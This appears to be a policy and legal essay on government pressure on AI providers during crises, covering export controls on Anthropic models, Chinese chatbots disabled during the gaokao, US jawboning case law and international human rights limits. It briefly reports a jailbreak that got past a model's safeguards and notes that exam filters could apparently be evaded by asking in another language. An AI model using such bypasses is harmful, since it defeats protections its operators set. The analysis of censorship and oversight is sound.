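# Should AI providers honour government requests to change model behaviour during crises?

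## What governments ask for and how a model can be changed

Governments ask AI providers to restrict their models, change the models' answers or withdraw the models. An AI provider is a company that runs a model as a service for the public or for customers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI in the United States and Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent in China. Model behaviour means what the model will and will not answer or do, and how it answers, including the effect of the provider's filters and instructions. Governments press hardest in a crisis, which here means an election period, war, civil unrest or security emergency that they give as the reason for the demand.

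On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt, traced the decision to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and reported that Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, had alerted the government. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days earlier. A provider in that position can withdraw the model from everyone, look for a narrower measure that satisfies officials, or keep the model running and fight the controls. It also has to decide what to tell customers who lose access.

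Export controls have the force of law, so this demand was an order, meaning a demand backed by legal power that the recipient can contest before a court or similar body. A company that defies an order usually breaks the law. A request is a demand by an official that carries no legal duty to comply, though it can come with considerable pressure. US law limits jawboning, the use of informal pressure to make a company restrict speech that officials may have no power to restrict directly.

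Outsiders do not know how often governments make either kind of request. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, describes an attempt to find out by the Oversight Board, where she is a member. Meta created and funds the Board to advise on its hard content decisions. In the summer of 2026 the Board filed freedom of information requests in five countries, asking about official pressure on AI companies, and all five refused. The refusals do not show how many demands governments make, but they do mean that the known cases are mostly those that attracted publicity, which may be a poor guide to those handled privately.

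### Where a provider can act

A chatbot's answer depends on several parts of a system, and the provider can change any of them. The timings below are rough and vary by company.

| Place of the change | Speed | Precision | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weeks to months | Low; effects spill into nearby topics | Almost nothing |
| Written behaviour rules | Weeks or longer when they work through training | Depends on the wording | The text, if the provider publishes it |
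| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Nothing, unless the text is public |
| Input and output filters | Hours to days | Good for known phrases or images, worse for topics | A refusal, often without a reason |
| Blocked search sources | Minutes to hours | Exact for the site, poor for the claim | A citation that never appears |
| Feature switched off | Minutes to hours | Low within the feature | A notice or an error |
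| Geoblocking | Hours | Good by country, apart from users who disguise their location | A notice or an error |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | None | The model is gone |

A model acquires most of its behaviour in training. Developers first fit it to a vast collection of text, then train it further in how to respond to people. A state can set conditions on either stage. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, covers, among other things, how developers screen their training data. A state can also shape a model without contacting its developer, by controlling what people publish. Chatbots could pass on official limits on online speech in this way, a risk that researchers raised in a study covered by the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions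 on online speech* (2026).

Training is poorly suited to emergencies because it is too slow to change a model within days, and a change made on one subject tends to affect others. The Global Network Initiative, whose members are technology companies, academics, investors and civil society groups working on free expression and privacy, warns that placing conditions on a model's inputs to restrict its outputs is likely to have disproportionate and unintended effects. It considers limits on outputs easier to tailor, provided they target illegal content, and notes that retraining a model afterwards is difficult.

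Usage policies set out what customers may use a model for, and some developers also publish documents on how the model itself should respond. OpenAI also has a written policy on removal requests. These documents are the easiest part of the system for outsiders to examine, but a published rule can be too vague to tell them much. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) cites the think tank's earlier research, which found that vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech and access to information. By April 2025 its researchers had found some models more open, so these rules do change over months.

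The system prompt is text that the provider inserts before each conversation and that the model processes along with the user's question. The provider can change it just by editing the text. But the model has to interpret the instructions, so if it is told not to discuss a riot in some city, it may also fail to answer questions about the city's history or about whether the trains are running.

Filters are separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. They can block a request or divert it to another model. Masnick describes a safeguard on Fable 5 that moved a user down to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a request looked dangerous. Filters stop casual users far better than determined ones, as the jailbreak that set off the June controls illustrates. This matters for judging a crisis demand, because officials usually justify the demand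 by pointing to determined users.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and a provider can remove a site from the results. The model then writes a fluent answer from the remaining sites. This may be the hardest fast measure for readers to notice.

The remaining measures are availability restrictions, which limit who can use a model or feature, where or when, without changing its answers. Switching off a feature is the mildest. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two leading Chinese chatbots, moved to close their tools for building custom characters before new government rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. Users lost custom tutors as well as companions because both ran on the same feature. Geoblocking applies a restriction only to users in one country, which limits the damage to that country but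 leaves its users with a worse service than everyone else.

Withdrawing a model stops all of its uses in order to prevent one. It can also affect users in other countries. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, concluded that African institutions could only partly protect themselves from a directive like the one in June by having American models hosted locally, because US export control law generally applies to the technology and the company wherever the server is. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours tighter limits on executive power over AI, objects that one official's decision can shut off an entire model. Cato would object to most such powers, but it is right about the scale of this one.

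A provider with a day to respond will therefore use a filter, a prompt or a switch, all of which are either crude or hard to see. But a company can also undo these measures in a day, and a restriction that ends with the emergency is much easier to defend than one trained into the model.

### Why an answer is unlike a post

Most of the experience with government demands comes from social media, and only part of it applies to AI models. An official who objects to a post can identify it by its address, author and date. The platform can delete the post, or hide it in one country, without changing the rest of the site. The author will probably notice and can appeal.

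A chatbot writes each answer for one person, and someone who words the question a little differently receives different text. Because there is no single item to take down, an official has to ask for a rule about a subject, and the provider has to write that rule before seeing the questions it might affect. This makes overreach hard to avoid, even when everyone involved is acting in good faith.

An AI provider's own system also produces the words, so the provider cannot disown them as easily as a platform can disown what its users write. This gives the provider a stronger claim that an official demand interferes with its own expression, but a weaker excuse when an answer is false. If an election office tells a provider that its chatbot is giving out the wrong polling date, the office is asking the company to correct its own mistake, and I can think of no good principle that would justify refusing.

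A single change also affects every conversation from then on. Platforms have filters and ranking systems that work at scale too, so this is a difference of degree. But a provider can edit a system prompt without having to find copies and rewordings of a post, as a censor on a social network must.

A chatbot's omissions are harder to notice than a deleted post, which some people will already have seen. A user whose chatbot avoids a subject has nothing to compare the reply with and may assume it is complete. Outsiders can detect the omission only by putting the same question to several systems, as the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) did for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Its testers asked Chinese chatbots about China's place in RSF's press freedom index, which was 178th of 180 countries in 2025. DeepSeek returned an apology that it had not been trained to answer.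 Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and an assurance that the government guarantees freedom of expression. Baidu's Ernie produced an attack on RSF as a Western political instrument.

The replies from Qwen and Ernie suggest that a provider can replace what it withholds with the official version, in the same helpful tone as the model's other answers, whereas a platform that takes down a post only removes information. RSF's title ("baked into Chinese chatbots") attributes this to the models themselves, though a test from outside cannot really distinguish the effects of training from those of a system prompt or a filter.

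### The 2025 university entrance examination

The use of these measures during China's university entrance examination, the gaokao, is a small and fairly innocent example, since few people would defend cheating. An exam is also not a crisis in the sense above. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that the country's most popular chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs of test papers in June 2025, while about 13.4 million students were taking the exam. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours and displayed a message about exam fairness. Qwen and Doubao still recognised pictures but refused questions about test papers.

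The restrictions varied in precision. According to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026), Alibaba's Tongyi app still recognised images unrelated to the exam, while Kimi rejected every image. Zhang (2025), in *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test*, found that some platforms had also disabled replies to keywords such as the names of exam subjects, and that the loudest complaints came from university students taking their own finals. Jiang (2025), in *AI Silenced for Gaokao in China... But There's a Catch*, suggested that the restrictions held at least in Mandarin, so people who asked in another language may have been able to get around them.

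Notice to users was just as uneven. *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑* (伍 and 霍, 2026) describes a test from June 2026, when the companies repeated the measure. Two journalists from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily sent Doubao the same image of a mock paper from two phones outside an exam site in Shenzhen. One phone displayed the reason for the closure and a promise that the function would return after each exam. The other displayed only a message that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed.

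Neither Ding nor Zhang cited an official order behind the 2025 switch-off. The nearest thing to one is a campaign that the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry announced on 30 May 2025. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, listed its targets as invented exam leaks, fake answer keys, and sellers who claimed that AI could forecast up to 80 percent of the questions. It mentioned no instruction to chatbot companies. Zhang quoted an industry insider who called the restrictions "a governance decision", and Zhang's article attributed them to a mixture of compliance, safety and concern for reputation. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes the companies as acting voluntarily, though many observers thought the move was coordinated.

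The companies revealed more a year later, when reporters asked them on 26 May 2026 about the coming exam. According to China Daily (2026) and City News Service, a Doubao representative replied that photo answering would be turned off, although no official notice had arrived. Baidu had received no directive. A representative of iFlytek, another AI company, had no firm instructions either but expected every large model to have some limit. Three days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV reported that all the main platforms it had contacted would apply special controls. The article also mentions that several ministries had held a conference on exam security that spring.

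So there is no public evidence of an order, and fairly good evidence that the companies did not need one. A private instruction remains possible, and Doubao's "yet" suggests that its staff thought a notice was normal. But a company that knows what its regulator wants may act before anyone asks. In that case, there is no demand to contest or to include in the company's transparency report, its periodic count of government demands.

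### Five kinds of intervention

Orders and requests are only some of the ways governments deal with AI providers. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, launched in October 2025, covers a wider range of interventions and sorts them into five types.

- Hard governance consists of binding laws, regulations and court decisions. China, for example, requires companies to file a security self-assessment of a model with the internet regulator before deployment, as the Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* notes.
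- Soft governance consists of non-binding standards, guidelines and principles, along with the incentives to follow them. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST is one that companies may adopt or ignore.
- Investment covers public money, and the steering of private money, for research, computing or favoured firms. India subsidises access to AI chips through its IndiaAI programme.
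- Procurement and usage covers the state's power as a customer. In June 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the US General Services Administration was considering privacy and security standards for companies whose language models process government information.
- Diffuse and informal interventions include policies that affect AI without aiming at it, such as energy policy, and also less open dealings: commercial diplomacy, officials who move between government and industry, and jawboning. Under Rishi Sunak the UK government secured an agreement, without legislation, for its AI Safety Institute to test leading models before release.

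The types of government intervention depend on one another. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* describes jawboning as working through the threat of regulation or the loss of benefits, so an informal call gets its force from the state's powers as lawmaker, investor and customer. A provider with a large government contract will feel more pressure from a mild suggestion than a provider without one.

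The scheme is limited as a guide to what a provider should do because it sorts interventions by instrument and leaves out their purpose. It puts an agreement to test a model for dangerous capabilities in the same category as a private, informal request about how a chatbot describes a minister. The instruments also change quickly. The brief's examples of export controls concern chips and the machines that make them, but less than eight months after the brief's launch, the US government applied such controls to finished models.

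*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a later call on the subject between the Initiative, its members and outside experts. Participants discussed the challenges companies face with demands to restrict AI content or functionality and demands for user data. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, explained that providers may hold prompts, inferences about the user and whole conversation histories, which can include highly personal information, sometimes more than people would share with a search engine. How much of this a government can obtain depends on what the company keeps and whether it can link the records to a person. Shreya Tewari, the Initiative's policy lead, added that police can also start with a prompt and try to find out who typed it. In the US case she cited, investigators did this in a narrow and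 justified way to solve a child safety crime.

The two sorts of demand overlap more than they seem to. A filter that blocks a forbidden subject has to recognise each attempt to raise it, and a provider that wants to prove the filter is narrow has to keep some record of what it blocked. If that record identifies users, it also shows who asked about the subject.

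## When a request becomes unlawful pressure

The US rule against jawboning comes from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It bars officials from using threats to suppress speech but leaves companies free to grant their requests. Courts developed the rule in disputes over bookshops, credit cards, insurance and social media. None of the main cases involved a chatbot, so an AI provider worried about an official's request has to reason by analogy from them.

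### From bookshops to insurers

The rule dates from Bantam Books v. Sullivan, a 1963 case. Genevieve Lakier sets out the facts in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, a 2026 law review article. In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a commission to fight juvenile delinquency. Its members voted on which publications were unsuitable for minors and sent booksellers notices listing 106 books and magazines. In the notices, the commission thanked the shops for their cooperation in removing the titles and told them that the police chief had the same list and that the attorney general would act for the commission if a shop did not comply. Police officers then visited some shops to ask what the owner had done. The commission could not prosecute anybody, but almost every bookseller removed the listed titles.

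A distributor and four publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court saw no restraint on speech, because a bookseller who ignored the notices risked only a prosecution, which would fail unless the books were obscene. The US Supreme Court disagreed. Justice William Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The justices objected that the commission had cleared the shelves without having to prove its case to a judge, and they did not ask whether any of the 106 titles was obscene. They still allowed officials to talk privately with a distributor to help him obey the law.

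The Supreme Court took no further case of this kind for about sixty years, and the lower courts disagreed about how much pressure made an official's request unlawful. Some judges focused on the official's aim. In 1968 a federal court in New York ruled against the city's police commissioner for stationing uniformed officers all day in shops that sold racy magazines. The officers threatened nobody, but sales at some shops fell by as much as half. Other judges required a serious threat. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out a billboard company's claim against the borough of New Hope, Pennsylvania. The borough's manager had written to a bank asking it to remove the company's billboards from its land. The bank's manager testified that he had wanted to stay in the council's "good graces", presumably because the bank hoped to build there. The court still found the pressure too slight compared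 with the threat of prosecution in the Rhode Island case.

In Backpage v. Dart (2015), the judges considered what the official was trying to achieve. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising site that he blamed for sex trafficking. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to cut ties with the site, and he mentioned the federal money-laundering law. His staff then phoned to say that he was about to hold a press conference and that its tone would depend on what the companies did. Both companies cut ties with Backpage. Dart had no power to prosecute the offences he had alluded to, and card company executives denied that he had coerced them. The appeals court still ruled against him, holding that a threat is unlawful even if it is empty and even if the target ignores it.

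The Supreme Court returned to the subject in NRA v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In early 2018, her department was investigating insurance sold under the National Rifle Association (NRA) brand, some of which broke state law, when a gunman attacked a school in Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo then privately told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated infractions if it stopped providing NRA-branded policies. She also sent insurers and banks letters about the reputational risks of dealing with gun groups. Several companies dropped the NRA.

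An appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit because Vullo had used even-handed language and had real violations to pursue. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". It made no difference that Vullo had offered leniency instead of threatening punishment. The insurers had broken the law, but she still could not use insurance enforcement to punish the NRA for its views. The justices were deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so they assumed that the NRA's account was true without finding that it was.

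The point about leniency may be the most useful part of the decision for AI companies. A provider might be waiting for an export licence, a merger approval or a defence contract when an official brings up its chatbot's answers. Hinting that the approval will go smoothly if the answers change is as unlawful as hinting that it won't if they stay the same.

### A pandemic case without a verdict

Murthy v. Missouri (2024) came closest to testing the rule in an emergency. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and a laptop belonging to the president's son, Hunter Biden. In 2023, Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana issued a sweeping injunction against federal officials. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed it but upheld much of his reasoning, and went further than earlier courts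 in two respects. It held that even polite requests from the FBI were coercive because the FBI is a law enforcement agency. It also held that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had broken the law by giving advice on health misinformation that platforms then relied on, whether or not the agency had threatened anyone.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, it held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction. To have standing, the right to bring a case, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. The platforms had their own rules against false content and, according to the opening summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), had announced in 2020 that they would apply those rules to posts about the pandemic. Justice Amy Coney Barrett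 concluded that the plaintiffs had not tied particular removals to particular officials or shown that the pressure was continuing. The majority did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

The case went back to Judge Doughty, who in November 2024 let the plaintiffs gather more evidence of their standing. Two months later Donald Trump returned to office and, on his first day, signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of trampling on free speech. Government lawyers were now defending conduct that their president had condemned. One plaintiff, Jay Bhattacharya, had to withdraw because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants. On 23 March 2026 the two sides signed a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reported that Doughty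 accepted it that week.

The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to get the plaintiffs' posts removed or demoted. It lasts ten years and does not cover other people's posts or AI companies. Officials may still give the platforms information and call a post wrong. If officials break the terms, the plaintiffs must complain and wait at least fifteen business days before returning to the judge, who can do little more than order the offending statement withdrawn.

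Both sides celebrated the settlement. The Missouri Attorney General's Office, in *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, described the decree as a check on the "Biden Administration's censorship regime". DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, objects that no court found that such a regime existed and that by 2026 the defendant wanted to lose. She adds that the decree still lets the agencies tell platforms that certain posts are false, which in her view is what they had actually done. The decree's text supports her main point, since the parties agreed that it was not an admission of any fact or law. The Brownstone Institute, which had no sympathy for the Biden administration, called the concessions "decorative". The largest American dispute over crisis-time pressure on platforms thus ended without a ruling on whether the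 pressure was lawful. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) has since announced the settlement of a similar suit, Berenson v. Biden.

### Telling persuasion from coercion

By the time of Vullo, several appeals courts were using four considerations to separate persuasion from coercion: the official's word choice and tone, whether the official had regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. These considerations are sensible, but judges can misapply them. The appeals court that dismissed the NRA's suit gave so much weight to Vullo's measured tone that it neglected how an insurer would hear a letter from the person who could investigate and fine it. The Supreme Court kept such considerations as "helpful guideposts" and looked at all the circumstances together.

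Lakier thinks the justices did much more than correct one misjudgement. In her view, judges should stop measuring how much pressure an official applied and ask whether the official was trying to get round the Constitution by using a threat or an inducement to obtain something the First Amendment would not let the official order. If so, the official has broken the law even if the company could easily have refused, or did refuse. The targeted speech need not be legal, either. A plaintiff must still identify conduct that a reasonable recipient could take as a threat of government action. Governor Gavin Newsom of California could call the NRA a "trash organization", and President Biden could accuse the platforms of killing people, because neither threatened a penalty.

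She prefers a flat rule mainly because officials make these approaches by phone or in meetings, where they leave little record. Judges will often misjudge the force of a half-documented threat. If plaintiffs also had to prove that the threat caused the removal, an official could always suggest that the company was responding to its customers.

Other courts may not accept this reading. Sotomayor wrote as though restating settled law and kept close to the facts, and Derek Bambauer, another legal scholar who studies jawboning, regarded the decision as procedural. Intent is also difficult to prove. Judges will still have to infer it mostly from the official's words and power and the recipient's reaction, so these older factors will probably survive as evidence of intent. If Lakier is right, though, weak pressure no longer excuses an official who meant to coerce.

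Members of Congress are a harder case. In 2023 an appeals court rejected a claim against Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had written to Amazon about a book on Covid-19 and warned of possible legal consequences. The judges reasoned that a single senator was too far from the levers of power for Amazon to feel threatened. Lakier replies that this depends on the senator, because a committee chair can schedule a hearing that a company dreads, or influence its public funding. (The Constitution gives lawmakers some immunity for legislative work, though not for everything they do.)

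In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, demanded material from 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. An inquiry like that could expose pressure that companies had kept quiet about, but it also puts them under pressure from the chair, who can publish embarrassing emails and has strong views about how their products should behave.

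### Whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech

The rule protects speech, so an official accused of pressuring an AI provider could reply that a chatbot's output is not speech. Courts have not settled this. One argument for protection is that developers choose the training material, write the rules on how the model should handle politics and edit the system prompt, much as an editor sets a magazine's policy. Users also have an interest, because they ask questions to learn things and often to write something of their own. But no person chose the words of a particular answer, and they may surprise the developer as much as anyone. Critics also worry that a company could invoke the First Amendment to avoid liability whenever a badly designed product hurts someone.

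In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway considered whether AI output is speech, in a Florida suit over a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot made by Character.AI. At that early stage she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

The closest Supreme Court case is Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how platforms could remove or demote posts. Most of the justices agreed that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its standards, and that a state may not override those choices to produce a political balance it prefers. But they sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. They also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no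 editorial standard. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves an AI tool to determine which posts are hateful.

A provider has a good argument under Moody if its staff wrote down how the model should treat political questions and trained it accordingly. The argument is weaker for an answer that nobody planned. In either case, the decision was about sorting posts written by people, whereas a chatbot composes its own text.

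On Lakier's account of Vullo, an official can break the rule by pressing a company over material that turns out to be unprotected. If so, a provider need not defend every sentence its model produces. But unprotected material such as obscene books is still speech, whereas a court might decide that machine output is a product and not speech at all. The provider would then have to rely on its users' rights.

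### Missouri's letters about a ranking

On 9 July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. There was no emergency, but the episode shows how the doctrine applies to chatbots. It began with a test by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship by technology companies. *Show us the code* (2025), an American Thinker commentary friendly to Bailey, reports that the group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Most put Trump last, and one refused to answer. JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* notes that the chatbots had brought up the word "shylock" and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist commentator. Bailey thought the Abraham Accords, the agreements Trump brokered between Israel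 and several Arab states, should have counted for more.

According to a law firm's summary, *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the office asked in its letters whether the company had ever had a policy that disfavoured people for their politics, and whether its algorithm had that effect in practice. The office also requested all documents about suppressing or obscuring inputs to produce a "deliberately curated response", and all documents about the training or design that had led to Trump's poor ranking. Taken literally, the request about inputs could cover most of the paperwork behind a language model.

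The legal basis was the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the Missouri Attorney General's Office claimed that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral and then delivered distorted history. The office also raised the possible loss of a federal "safe harbor", meaning Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. That protection probably does not cover text that a company's own model writes. But the office also strengthened the companies' free speech claim by treating the chatbots' answers as the companies' own.

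Singer and colleagues describe the letters as seeking voluntary responses, so they were requests, not orders. Less than two weeks earlier, the office had announced a Civil Investigative Demand, a formal legal instrument that can compel answers, over Google's and Meta's treatment of content about firearms (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta*, 2025). Another state had already applied consumer law to a chatbot. The Montana Department of Justice (2024) wrote to Google about Gemini in February 2024, citing the state's consumer protection and human rights statutes.

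Platformer asked two First Amendment scholars about the Missouri letters. Lakier said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how the companies' products ranked the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". Platformer also noted that Bailey had been a leading figure in the Murthy litigation, in which Missouri complained of similar pressure. It added that he had not written to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had recently been calling itself MechaHitler. Grok was one of the six chatbots in the original test.

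A court applying Vullo would have considerable evidence of unlawful pressure. Bailey could enforce the statute he cited, and he declared publicly that the companies' conduct "may very well violate Missouri law". He also said publicly that his purpose was to push back against "censorship targeted at our President". His best defence is that he requested information in his letters and did not tell anyone to alter a ranking. States may police false advertising, and if a company promised neutrality while secretly instructing its model to favour one party, an attorney general would have good reason to investigate. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a matter of judgement, and it is hard to see how a state could prove one false. The scholars are probably right, though no judge has ruled on the question.

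The main cases dealt with officials who wanted speech removed, but Bailey seemed to want kinder words about Trump. Lakier argues that the rule should apply to both, since government normally may not force people to speak or silence them. She could find no decision on the point. In the Nixon years, White House aides pressed television executives for friendlier coverage, and one aide reported afterwards that the networks were "very much afraid of us", but nobody sued. The federal "Preventing Woke AI" order raises a related problem in government purchasing.

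OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond to Platformer, and neither the companies nor the state appears to have announced a reply, a lawsuit or a change to any chatbot. The companies may have ignored the letters or answered them privately. According to Douek, winning in court is often not the goal of such letters, because documents can embarrass a company into changing its policies. Eight months later Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, signed the consent decree in the Murthy case. Missouri agreed in the decree that government may not threaten social media companies, formally or informally, to make them suppress protected speech.

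### Why so few targets sue

In almost all of these cases, somebody other than the company under government pressure went to court. Backpage sued after the card companies gave in, and the NRA sued after the insurers did. In the 1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence off the air in the early evening. The programmes' writers sued, while network executives testified that they alone had made the decision.

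Lakier explains this by how much a company loses by complying. In 1962 President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold down their prices. Within a year the companies raised prices anyway, because their business depended on what they charged. In 1971 the FCC warned radio stations about songs that glorified drugs, and its staff circulated a list of 22 titles. Stations across the country dropped the songs, and some stopped playing certain artists altogether, because they lost very little by doing so and could have lost their whole business if the FCC took away their licences.

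An AI provider is closer to the radio station. Changing its system prompt takes almost no effort, and few customers will leave because a chatbot has become vague about one subject. Refusing may do it far more harm. Providers sometimes resist, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted its usage limits lifted. But a company that agrees with the officials has nothing to sue over, and neither does one that guesses what they want, as the Chinese chatbot companies apparently did during the university entrance exam. Legal remedies are also limited. Congress allows people to claim damages from state officials who violate the First Amendment but has not created an equivalent claim against federal officials, so a company that has already complied with a federal agency could win little more than an order against future threats.

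A company that officials threaten directly does not have to show that it gave in, but after Murthy, a user who wants an injunction has to show that official pressure caused them a specific harm and is likely to do so again. This was difficult even for people who could point to a deleted post. A chatbot user has no such post and usually cannot tell why an answer was unhelpful. The Murthy majority also held that people cannot sue over censorship that kept them from hearing others unless they have a concrete connection to a particular speaker. It is unclear whether a chatbot could be that speaker.

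Even a user with standing would struggle to get evidence. Plaintiffs must normally set out specific facts before a judge lets them demand documents, and courts dismissed nearly all the recent social media cases before that stage. The NRA knew what Vullo had allegedly offered in a private meeting partly because a confidential source had told it. Some reformers therefore want laws that require officials to disclose their contacts with companies.

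The First Amendment restricts federal, state and local officials in the United States, but not foreign governments. An interior ministry elsewhere can threaten an American provider's local staff without violating it, and the provider would have to rely on that country's own law or on international human rights law. For a company with users in a hundred countries, the First Amendment covers only a small part of the government pressure it will face.

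### Warnings that officials should be free to give

Judges who read the rule narrowly had a serious concern that a broader reading would deter officials from speaking. In a case about a federal commission that wrote to retailers of Playboy and Penthouse, an appeals court feared that officials would be "virtually immobilized" if every criticism of a publication became a constitutional violation. Officials often know things that companies do not. A provider whose model is helping someone plan an attack would want to hear from the police, election offices can help companies recognise false voting information, and security agencies have long advised newspapers on the risks of publishing particular material.

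The Fifth Circuit's approach in the Missouri case would have put such warnings at risk. Ashutosh Bhagwat, a law professor, gave the example of the FBI telling a platform that an account is a front for the Islamic State and persuading it to close the account. Under the Fifth Circuit's standard, the FBI would have broken the law just by succeeding, whereas under Vullo it would have done so only if it had attached a threat or a promise.

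There is also evidence that large companies can say no. During the pandemic, the platforms turned down many of the government's suggestions, and officials complained about it. That weakens the Fifth Circuit's assumption that a request from a powerful agency is coercive in itself. This evidence is less reassuring for a small AI company.

Lakier suggests that officials can protect themselves by explaining why they think the material is unlawful, citing the statute and being clear about what they have the power to do. Rhode Island's commission did none of this and left booksellers to guess why a title was on the list. A provider can also ask the official for this information, preferably in writing, and ask what will happen if it refuses. An agency that only wants to pass on a warning should be able to answer easily. Some cautious officials will say less than they should for fear of a lawsuit,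 a drawback that Lakier accepts.

The question is harder when the danger is real but the official also makes a veiled threat. In Bantam Books, once the justices had found coercion, they did not weigh the harm of juvenile crime against the booksellers' rights. Lakier takes this to mean that no public interest, however strong, can justify informal censorship. On that view, an official who believes that a model must change tonight can lawfully either try to persuade the company or use a legal power that a court can review, if one exists.

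## What counts as a crisis and what emergency law permits

Calling a situation a crisis gives a government power over an AI provider only where a law provides for it, and legal definitions of a crisis are much narrower than the everyday meaning. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states, refers to a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, requires extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the Union or a significant part of it. An ordinary election meets neither definition, and a riot in one city probably doesn't either.

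A crisis can still strengthen the factual case for a government's request. If a chatbot wrongly tells people a bridge is open, they will waste time in an ordinary week, but they may die during an evacuation. Withholding an answer also does more harm in a war, when people need to know which roads are under fire and have more reason than usual to check what ministers tell them. The government therefore has to show what harm a particular kind of answer would do.

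### The three-part test

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any media, so it covers people who ask a chatbot questions. Its third paragraph lets states limit that freedom if they meet what lawyers call the three-part test. The state must set the limit by law. It may do so only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The limit must also be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

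The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained these conditions in its General Comment 34 (2011). The law must be public and clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion. The government has to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and that threat. If a milder measure would work, the government must use it.

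Suppose that during riots an interior ministry phones a provider and asks it to stop its chatbot discussing the protests. Public order is on the list of aims, but the demand fails because it has no basis in law. Now suppose the ministry uses a statute against inciting violence to order the provider to block instructions for making petrol bombs. That order would probably pass. An order under the same statute to block all discussion of the protests would not, because it would also stop people finding out which streets to avoid or whether the police had shot someone.

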